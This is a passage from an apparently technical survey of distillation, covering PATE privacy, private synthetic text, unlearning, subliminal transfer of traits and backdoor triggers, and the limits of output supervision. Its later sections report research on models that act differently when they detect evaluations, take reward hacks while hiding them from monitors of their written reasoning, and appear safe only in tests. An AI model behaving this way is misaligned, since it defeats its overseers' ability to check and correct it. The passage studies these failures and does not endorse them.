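PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) instead adds the noise after training the teachers and before training the student. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) split the sensitive data into separate shards and train one teacher on each, using any training method. The teachers then vote on a label for each input in a public transfer set. The system adds random noise to each label's vote count and gives the student only the label with the highest noisy count.

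Suppose a hospital trains 250 teachers, and on one public scan 180 vote for pneumonia, 40 for bronchitis and 30 for no disease. Ana's record is in only one teacher's shard, so removing it can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from pneumonia to bronchitis, and the counts become 179, 41 and 30. Pneumonia still leads by 138 votes, so this answer reveals almost nothing about Ana.

Noise is necessary because other votes are close. If the counts are 84, 83 and 83, the same switch makes them 83, 84 and 83, and the winner changes. Without noise, someone who knew how the other teachers voted could see the effect of Ana's record. Papernot and colleagues add Laplace noise with a scale of $1/\gamma = 20$ to the counts. Pneumonia then has about a 35% chance of winning the close vote with Ana's record and 33% without it.

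Each noisy answer is $(2\gamma, 0)$-differentially private regardless of how the teachers vote. With $\gamma = 0.05$, that is $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per answer. (The paper's discussion of its experiments gives 0.05, but its theorem gives 0.1.) Adding up the privacy losses of 100 answers gives $\varepsilon = 10$. A tighter bound on the total gives $\varepsilon = 5.8$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

The cost falls further when the teachers agree. The probability that noise makes a label other than the most popular one, $j^*$, win is at most

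$$\sum_{j \ne j^*} \frac{2 + a_j}{4}\, e^{-a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the number of votes by which $j^*$ leads label $j$, divided by the noise scale of 20. For 180, 40 and 30 votes, $a_j$ is 7 for bronchitis and 7.5 for no disease, and the sum is 0.21% + 0.13%, or about 0.34%. After Ana's teacher switches, it is 0.36%. The student receives "pneumonia" more than 99.6% of the time in both cases, so there is very little for an attacker to detect. By the paper's formula, 100 answers with votes like these would cost only about $\varepsilon = 1.5$ in total.

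This lower figure depends on the votes, which depend on the private data, so publishing it exactly could reveal something about that data. The 2016 results do not include the noise needed to publish it safely.

Each answer from the voting teachers weakens the privacy guarantee, so the public needs a student to query instead. Once the student has its labels, the teachers can be withheld from the public. By the post-processing theorem, the public can then query or inspect the student without limit and without weakening the guarantee further.

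PATE can also protect everything a person contributed if the developer puts all of that person's records in one shard. If the records are spread over three shards, they can change three teachers' votes.

### What PATE costs

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the 250 teachers averaged 84% accuracy because each had so little data. Their noisy vote was right 93% of the time. The student reached 98% with 100 labelled images because it also learned from thousands of unlabelled ones.

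Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, improved the method by switching to Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values, and by giving the student no answer when too few teachers agreed. The check for agreement also needs noise, because it uses the votes. Answers from close votes weaken the privacy guarantee most and are the most likely to be wrong, so withholding them improves both privacy and accuracy.

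| Task | Version | Answers given | $\varepsilon$ | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Income (Adult) | 2018 | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
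| 150 printed characters | 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

The 2018 version loses around one percentage point of accuracy on the first three tasks and nearly seven on the last, which is recognizing printed characters. This last task is the closest to real data, because some classes are much rarer than others and at least 10% of the examples are mislabelled. It also required 5,000 teachers and 65 million training images, which few hospitals could supply.

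PATE probably reduces the student's accuracy mostly on rare cases. If only one patient in the data has a certain disease, only one teacher can learn about it, and the other 249 will outvote that teacher. PATE therefore keeps the student from learning the kind of example that Feldman argues a model has to memorize to be accurate.

### Distillation defences without a proof

Several other defences resemble PATE but have no guarantee. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, as Jagielski and colleagues describe it, builds its transfer set from inputs that are far enough from the private examples and that the teacher labels with fairly high confidence. Another defence distils the model repeatedly. These steps may well reduce leakage, but none limits how much one record can change the teacher's answers. Choosing inputs by their distance from the private examples also uses those examples again, so a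 student trained on those inputs would have no guarantee even if its teacher were private.

SELENA looks most like PATE, but it trains its teachers on overlapping parts of the data, so one record can influence several of them. It also adds no noise to their answers.

### Private training of both models

PATE suits tasks with a limited number of labels. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every position in a text, and each choice would require another vote, which would use more of the privacy budget. Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues (2022) also note in *Differentially Private Model Compression* that PATE does worse than DP-SGD on complex datasets, and they use DP-SGD to compress BERT.

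Their teacher and student train on the same private data. Training only the student with clipping and noise would not guarantee privacy, even though the student is the model the developer releases, because the teacher's answer to each example depends on the whole dataset. Clipping limits the influence of Ana's own example on the student, but her record has also changed the teacher's answers to everyone else's examples. They therefore train both models privately and divide a total privacy budget of $\varepsilon < 4.25$ between them.

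The table gives average accuracy on four standard language tasks. The half-size students start with six of the twelve layers from the public version of BERT. Copying these layers does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

| Model | Teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | None | 85.2% |
| Half-size BERT | None | 80.0% |
| Half-size BERT | Private | 80.3% |
| Half-size BERT | Not private | 81.1% |
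| DistilBERT | None | 81.9% |
| DistilBERT | Private | 81.5% |

Every model in the table was trained with DP-SGD, but the student of the non-private teacher has no guarantee. Making the teacher private lowered its student's score by only 0.8 points. However, distillation hardly helped: a half-size student did almost as well without a teacher, and DistilBERT, which had already learned from BERT on public text, did slightly better without one. In this setting, a developer might as well train the small model privately without a teacher. Mireshghallah and colleagues had more success with pruning, which sets half of the full model's parameters to zero during private training and roughly preserves its accuracy.

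*DP-OPD* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from a teacher. It uses on-policy distillation with a fixed teacher and adds noise only in the student's training, so the whole privacy budget goes to the student. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the student predicted text better than one trained privately without a teacher. It also did better than a student trained on text from a private teacher, with a perplexity of 41.68 versus 44.15 on Yelp reviews and 30.63 versus 32.43 on patents. By Mireshghallah and colleagues' argument, this method protects the private text only if the teacher never trained on it. All the comparisons are between private methods, so they don't show how much privacy reduces accuracy.

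### Private synthetic text

Developers can also fine-tune a language model with differential privacy, have it write new text, and train students on that text in the ordinary way. This is hard distillation from a private teacher, so by the post-processing theorem, the teacher's privacy guarantee also holds for every student.

The guarantee is easy to pass on, but the text is often poor. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five language models on three text datasets at four levels of privacy. Under stronger privacy, the models' texts were at least 77% shorter, at least 9% less grammatical and at least 10% less varied in their word pairs. Classifiers that used the texts were less accurate at tasks such as identifying a cause of death from an interview with the family.

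*ContinuousBench* (2026) tests whether students learn the facts in the original text. Students trained on ordinary synthetic text could answer questions about those facts, but students trained on private synthetic text mostly could not. This held at both $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 100$, with models of 1 and 4 billion parameters. The private text could still resemble the original in overall style and content, so resemblance is a poor predictor of what a student will learn from it.

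The result at $\varepsilon = 100$ is surprising because a guarantee that weak rules out practically nothing, so the facts must have been lost because of the training method. *ContinuousBench* considers gradient clipping as one explanation, since it limits how much a model can learn from any one example even when there is very little noise. If that is right, better private training could recover some of the lost knowledge at the same $\varepsilon$. At a small $\varepsilon$, though, the student must not be able to learn a fact that appears in only one person's record, because that is what the guarantee is meant to prevent.

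*SynBench* (2025) finds that the quality of private synthetic text falls as the private data become less like the generator's pretraining data. This is a problem for hospitals, whose records are unlike most public text. The paper also warns that some results look better than they should because part of the "private" data was already in the pretraining data, and the guarantee doesn't cover pretraining. *SynBench* detected signs in the synthetic text that particular records were in the training data, even at small values of $\varepsilon$. These signs don't necessarily mean that the guarantee failed, because differential privacy permits a small amount of leakage, but a developer who relies on the guarantee should check what data the generator was trained on before private training began.

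## Whether hidden abilities and traits pass through a teacher's outputs

Besides training records, a model can hold abilities and preferences that it doesn't show. An ability may never appear in tests, and a preference may have no bearing on the questions people ask. Experiments on unlearning suggest that a hidden ability does not pass to a new student that imitates the model, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a hidden preference can, even through lists of numbers. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the students started from different weights (parameter values).

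### A suppressed ability and a fresh student

Unlearning methods try to remove something a model has learned, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. They usually only suppress it, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still happens when a model's outputs match those of a model that never had the ability.

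In their language experiment, the researchers trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They wanted to remove the model's ability in Korean. They also trained an oracle, a second model of the same design, on the English alone. In a parallel arithmetic experiment, they wanted to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

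They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both the wanted and the unwanted material. One student started from the reference model and the other from random weights, and both came to match the oracle almost perfectly. The researchers then trained the oracle and both students on the unwanted material for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and compared each model's fastest recovery. The student that started from the reference model quickly regained the ability, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

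Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs, even on Korean text, but differ greatly in how fast they learn Korean. A latent ability depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute, whereas a behavioural property like accuracy depends only on the function.

Nothing hidden passed through the outputs in this experiment, though, because the oracle had no ability in Korean. The first student kept an ability in Korean that was already in its own weights. The data processing inequality does not limit this, because those weights came from training on Korean.

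A second experiment is more informative because its teachers still had a latent ability to pass on. Lee and colleagues made these teachers by applying three unlearning methods to the reference model. One method trains the model to give every token about the same probability on Korean text. The teachers relearned the ability quickly, which showed that they had kept it in latent form. The researchers then distilled each teacher into a student with random starting weights, using unlabelled pretraining data. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

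The benefit depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, the best method left its teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. The least successful method left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and its student also resisted relearning less well. The test measures only the speed of relearning, so it doesn't rule out that a faint trace of the ability passed to the students.

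### Starting from a partly randomized copy

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged student's weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. With $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is entirely random. The student then trains on the undamaged model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

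The researchers measured robustness on a scale from the unlearned model to a model retrained on filtered data. Suppose that after a relearning attack, the unlearned model gets 80% of multiplications right, the retrained model 20% and the repaired student 35%. The student is then 45 points below the unlearned model, which is 75% of the 60-point gap between the unlearned and retrained models.

More damage increased robustness but took longer to repair. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning of Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

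The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues tried a more realistic task, using an existing language model, Gemma-2-2B, and a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. They shrank every weight by a quarter, added no noise, and repaired the model by distillation. It relearned the dangerous material more slowly than models that had only unlearned it, but its score on a test of general knowledge was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining corpus.

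### A preference that passes through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published the final version of their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest, without the instruction. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it named the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning.

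The size of the effect varies widely between replications. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on 100,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named cats 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on a million lists named cats 57–80% of the time.

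Abilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to count the letters in a phrase, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher's was 95.2%. A control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

They also tested an ability the student could not have had beforehand, predicting the outputs of a small random network. The teacher learned this from 50,000 examples, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. The student trained only on word lists and everyday answers, from which the researchers had removed all digits and task-related words. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a linear formula fitted to the task data. The ability transferred only when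 the student received the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, as the task requires, but the numbers had no predictive value.

The difference between abilities and preferences therefore doesn't fully explain the conflict with the unlearning experiments. The teachers also differed in that Dubiński and colleagues' would use their new abilities whenever someone asked, whereas Lee and colleagues' had learned not to use theirs.

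### Why imitation can move a student towards its teacher

If the teacher and student start from the same weights and the changes are small, the student's first training step cannot move it away from the teacher, whatever inputs the engineers use.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta$ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $z(\theta)$ be the list of all the logits that a model with weights $\theta$ produces on the transfer set, and let $J$ be the matrix of their slopes, which records how much each logit changes when each weight changes. The teacher's logits are then approximately

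$$z(\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx z(\theta_0) + J\Delta$$

The student reduces half the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's. At the start that difference is $-J\Delta$, so the gradient is $-J^\top J\Delta$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

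$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative. It is zero only if $J\Delta = 0$, which means that the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for the transfer set. (Matching probabilities instead of logits gives a weighted version of the same squared length.)

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its output on number lists is $a + b$, and its liking for cats is $b$. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's $b$ by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. Training the student to match only the new number output raises both of its weights equally, so its liking for cats also rises, although its training data contained nothing about cats. If the number output were just $a$, the teacher's number output would not have changed and the student would have learned nothing.

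The result does not guarantee that any particular trait passes. If fine-tuning lowered the teacher's $a$ by 2 and raised its $b$ by 1, its number output would fall by 1, and the student would lower both weights. The inner product is still positive, $(-1)(-2) + (-1)(1) = 1$, but the student's preference for cats has weakened. The guarantee is stronger if the teacher's whole change was a single small gradient step on one task. In that case, to first order, the student's first step cannot worsen its performance on that task. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives this case for a network whose outputs share the same internal features, and notes that the guarantee is empty if training on the teacher's example would leave the features of the student's input unchanged.

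Real training takes many steps, and the slopes in $J$ change along the way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied students that learned to recognize handwritten digits by matching only a teacher's auxiliary outputs, which do not represent digits. On 78% of steps, imitation also pushed the student towards better digit recognition. The imitation and recognition directions were only weakly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). The students still averaged 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

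Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer weakens again if the teacher moves too far from the shared starting point. They also measured how much of a teacher's change is visible in a limited set of outputs. Their teacher recognized digits normally but had learned to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same clean model and imitated the teacher only on digits. For convolutional networks, a standard design for images, almost none of the relevant change was visible in the digit outputs, and the student picked up almost none of the confusion. For a small, simpler network, about 11% of the change was visible, and the student confused the two items 41% as often as its teacher. For a network built from quantum operations, 73% was visible, and the student confused them 95% as often.

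### The dispute over shared starting weights

The derivation does not apply when the teacher and student have different starting weights. The difference between their outputs then reflects everything that distinguishes the two models, and the same weight may have a different function in each. Transfer is therefore not guaranteed, but it may still be possible.

Hadley and Gultepe (August 2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the teacher and student must share their starting weights for a preference to pass between them. They suggest that an instruction to love owls changes the numbers a teacher generates through accidental connections in its weights, and that only a student with the same connections can pick up the preference from those numbers. To test this, they added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights. If meaningful associations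 carried the preference, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a preference, but the experiment did not include pairs of different models.

Other results from 2026 support this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal state, and that the student learns a similar vector. They argue that transfer between models fails because different models represent the same concept in different directions. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student from another model family on their letter-counting teacher's answers, the student's accuracy stayed just under 10%. The student could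 learn to count, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

In October, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reported transfer between models that shared none of the properties previously thought necessary. They used small language models whose pretraining they could compare closely, and even retrained two of them after discovering that released models with supposedly different starting weights had the same ones. Each student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred a certain animal, while control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every comparable control, and the median gain among the students that did so:

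| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
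| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining. The derivation requires the models to have the same weights when fine-tuning begins, which is true only in the rows marked "same model". Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover the other rows, including the one where the models had the same initial weights but were trained on their data in a different order.

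Transfer occurred in every row of the table far more often than chance would explain. For Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, compared with at most 586 in 95% of random reshufflings of the results. But the gains were usually small, and the table leaves out the many runs that did not beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training the students for so long that they became worse at predicting ordinary text, though the OLMo models hardly deteriorated.

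In a test on larger models, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* trained a Llama student on the same million lists that had made Qwen students name cats 57–80% of the time. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Transfer through numbers can therefore happen without shared starting weights, but it is usually much stronger with them.

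It is less clear what carries the preference between different models. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teacher's lists with random ones drawn at the frequencies the teacher used. When the student was the same Pythia model as the teacher, these lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect. Frequencies are a simple signal that a different model might also respond to. In Hadley and Gultepe's example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. However, in OLMo, where transfer between different models was more common than in Pythia, frequencies produced only 5–36% of the effect.

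Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation with the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But the preference was partly visible in the training signal, because even when the text mentions no animals, the teacher gives the word "bear" a higher probability than it would without the preference, and the student learns to do the same. In tests that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced transfer. Removing them eliminated nearly all transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one, though some remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

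Studies also disagree about which training methods produce subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank training (usually LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added parameters, and only with optimizers that scale each parameter's updates separately. Tang and colleagues produced it by training all of Pythia's weights with plain gradient descent at a high enough learning rate, so neither condition is necessary.

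### What the student acquires

A student may acquire something related to the teacher's trait more strongly than the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the outputs of teachers with 30 different preferences of the same kind, such as colours, and measured how much more probable each of the 30 answers became. If the teacher preferred emerald, the probability of the student answering "green" could rise more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of tests, another answer gained more than the teacher's own, though the teacher's own still gained the most more often than the one in 30 expected by chance. Testing a student only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss a change.

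Amjith and colleagues found that students may pick up a teacher's focus on a subject without picking up whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of a teacher that loved cats. Students did pick up the teacher's attitude to the colour crimson, which they named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if it hated it.

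The effect also extended to images. The students could process both text and pictures, and after training only on numbers, nearly all of them represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like the teacher's favourite thing. When the researchers used these students to interpret prompts for an image generator, prompts that didn't specify which animal to show, such as "A spotted animal", produced the teacher's favourite animal 4 to 9 percentage points more often than before. Colours and art styles barely changed. Amjith and colleagues explain that the animal depends on the whole prompt, and the student slightly shifts how every word is represented, while a dress's colour depends mainly on the word "dress".

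### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless a particular trigger appears in its input. A student may struggle to imitate this behaviour because the transfer set may never contain the trigger.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained teachers from three model families to refuse requests that contained a certain rare string, then distilled each into a smaller student. When none of the 3,000 transfer prompts contained the string, the behaviour did not pass to the student in any family. The students refused requests with the string at most 0.4 percentage points more often than requests with similar strings.

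When 150 of the prompts contained the string, many students learned to refuse, but what they learned depended on the examples as well as on the teacher. In two of the families, when the string always came at the end, students trained without a teacher, on human-written answers and the same 150 refusals, learned the behaviour almost as well as the distilled students. In the third family, only the distilled students learned it. One family's teachers also refused when the string came in the middle of a request, but their students mostly refused only when it came at the end, where it had appeared in their training data.

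*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) left all examples of the triggered behaviour out of the transfer set. Students trained on text sampled from the teacher refused triggered prompts 1.7% of the time on average, no more than untrained models did. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities refused 20% of the time, and 85.5% in the most extreme case. In that case, parts of the trigger also occurred in ordinary training text, so the student may have seen how the teacher responded to something close to the trigger.

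Mansurov and colleagues contrast this with benchmark knowledge, which they report students picked up even from numbers sampled from the teacher. The evidence is uneven. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the teacher had trained on, a student trained on its numbers scored 29.8% and a student of an ordinary teacher scored 28.3%, a difference of three questions out of 198. On ARC, another science test, the gap was clearer, at 56.3% and 47.4%. But the teacher had trained on different ARC questions from those in the test, which suggests that the student gained some general skill rather than memorized answers. Most of the comparisons also come from single training runs.

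Dubiński and colleagues show that a trigger-dependent rule can pass through unrelated data when the teacher and student start from the same model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for about 90,000 number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names or no name. The rule also worked for names the teacher had not trained on.

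A student trained on sampled numbers instead of probabilities needed 4.5 million lists. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues' students trained on 3,000 examples, so their negative result for sampled text shows that little passes on at that scale, but does not rule out transfer with far more data.

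### What decides whether a trait passes

A linear model shows how starting weights can both preserve an old ability and help a new trait pass. Suppose a student starts with weights $s$ and trains by gradient descent until it matches a teacher with weights $t$ on every input in the transfer set. It ends with

$$s + P(t - s)$$

where $P$ keeps only the directions that affect the outputs on those inputs. In all other directions, the student keeps its starting weights.

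If the student starts from the teacher's starting weights, $t - s$ is the change $\Delta$ that gave the teacher its trait, so the student acquires whatever part of $\Delta$ is visible in the outputs. If it starts from random weights, it also has to learn everything else the teacher learned, and the directions that are not visible in the outputs stay random. If it starts from a model that can use Korean, those directions may still encode Korean. Deep networks are more complicated, because two of them can give the same output on every input, including Korean text, and still have different internal features. Such a difference would explain why one of Lee and colleagues' students relearned so much faster than the other.

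Shared starting weights matter less when the outputs reveal more about the teacher. A student could recover all the weights of the linear teacher that had memorized random labels once it had as many logits as there were weights, regardless of its own starting weights. Lee and colleagues' newly initialized students also received full probabilities, but these evidently did not reveal the suppressed ability.

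The transfer set determines which parts of the teacher's change the student sees. Zhang and Chen's student could learn about trousers and sandals only to the extent that the change affected the teacher's answers about digits. The inputs don't have to resemble the trait, just as the teacher's answers about other photographs showed whether it had trained on a particular parrot. But inputs that bring out the trait directly usually teach it much faster, as the 150 triggered prompts did. Lee and colleagues' unlabelled pretraining data included Korean text, which would normally teach a student Korean, but the unlearned teachers had learned to give uninformative answers on that text.

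A trait cannot pass to a student if it does not change the teacher's outputs on the transfer set. An instruction to love cats is active during every prompt, so it can affect every number the teacher writes. Blank and colleagues found no transfer to students for four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, whose vectors had no effect on the model's stated preferences. A trigger-dependent behaviour usually has less effect on ordinary inputs, and the smaller that effect, the less a student can learn about the behaviour. The French rule evidently still changed the teacher's number probabilities a little, although a person reading the lists would have seen nothing unusual.

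These conditions matter for the partly randomized copies because a lightly damaged copy has much in common with its unlearned teacher. If such a copy relearns Korean quickly, some of the ability may have survived the damage, or distillation may have restored some of it subliminally. To separate these explanations, researchers could repair one of two identical damaged copies with the unlearned model and the other with the oracle that never learned Korean. If the copy repaired with the unlearned model relearned Korean faster, some of the ability probably passed through that teacher's outputs.

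## What supervising outputs can establish about hidden dispositions

Developers want a model to behave well in situations nobody has tested, and for reasons that still apply when nobody is checking. If privacy does not reliably pass through a teacher's outputs, perhaps these dispositions can't either, and a supervisor who sees only outputs can never ensure that a model has them.

### The argument from privacy

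The argument can be put in three steps:

1. A model's outputs on the supervised inputs do not determine all of its properties. Privacy is one example.
2. Training a model to imitate outputs, or grading the outputs it produces, constrains only those outputs.
3. Therefore a supervisor who only supplies or grades outputs cannot instil the other properties in a model or verify that it has them.

The first premise is true, as the two hospitals' identical models showed. The Pythia experiment adds little support, because it measured how much the student revealed about its own transfer set. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about dispositions in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where the same supervised outputs led to different values. They fine-tuned two Llama models on the same statements of taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, one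 model had trained on documents that explained these tastes by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

The second premise is true of the training error but not of training as a whole. Many models fit the supervised outputs equally well, and the starting weights and training method determine which one a developer gets. Subliminal learning shows that training on number lists can instil a preference for cats. Useful dispositions can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a grader scores highly, and included a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. OpenAI reports that the model improved on dozens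 of evaluations of deception, harmful advice and other problems, even when the trait data came from a single domain.

So a supervisor can instil a disposition that the supervised outputs don't show. The outputs just don't guarantee it.

The claim about verification is stronger. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers two hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, about how a model behaves in every situation. An evaluation $E$ cannot distinguish them if

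$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every possible set of results } D \text{ of } E$$

Repeating the evaluation doesn't help, since both hypotheses predict the same results each time. The problem is worse if the model can detect evaluations, because it can then behave differently during them. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to do this. It complied when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the signal was implicit. This proves that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. Tests can still refute a claim of good behaviour, since one bad answer is enough.

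### Three meanings of "hidden disposition"

A hidden disposition can be behaviour on inputs the model has not yet received. For example, a coding agent might delete its logs if it ever got access to them. This is a behavioural property, because the function the model computes already determines what it would do. The supervisor has not tested those inputs, so wider testing helps. If an evaluator tries 10,000 random requests and finds no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day, and the estimate holds only if the model treats real and test requests alike.

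A hidden disposition can also be a model's reason for producing an output. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that decides against cheating on a programming task by hard-coding the answers the tests expect, because a grader would probably notice. Another model solves the task without thinking about what would score well. The two may write the same code, but the first has no reason to avoid cheating once it believes that nobody will notice.

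Finally, "hidden disposition" can mean a trace of particular training data. Suppose one model recommends a drug because it trained on the manufacturer's advertisements, and another recommends it because it trained on clinical trials. If the two models compute the same function, no query can reveal which one learned from advertisements. The analogy with privacy fully holds only for this meaning, because it is defined relative to the training data, as leakage is. The distinction matters to an auditor who asks where a recommendation came from, but not to someone who asks only what the model will recommend next.

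### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models reason in writing before they answer. That reasoning is also an output, and training can change it without changing the behaviour it describes, so it may not show the model's actual reasons.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which this happened by accident. In a small training run separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a high score without doing the task as intended. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them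 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had largely stopped taking shortcuts.

These figures measure different things. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer telltale words rather than mentioning fewer shortcuts. The model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end, so it remained useful for catching them, but finding no mention of a shortcut had become much weaker evidence that the model had taken none.

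In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change in wording, but it does not show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which the model may have learned because they scored well.

The run supports the argument from privacy in one respect, since the supervised text improved while the behaviour got worse. However, Google found the shortcuts by examining the solutions, which are also outputs, so the shortcuts were not hidden in the way a training record can be, and better grading could have discouraged them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a similar problem with ordinary performance scores. In its four test environments, models learned tricks such as appearing safe only in test-like situations, and in some cases their score held steady or rose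 as the trick spread.

Written reasoning can be hard to interpret even when nobody penalizes it. OpenAI reports that, by the end of one reinforcement learning run, some of a model's reasoning about oversight was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being evaluated.

### Telling grader-pleasing from following the developer

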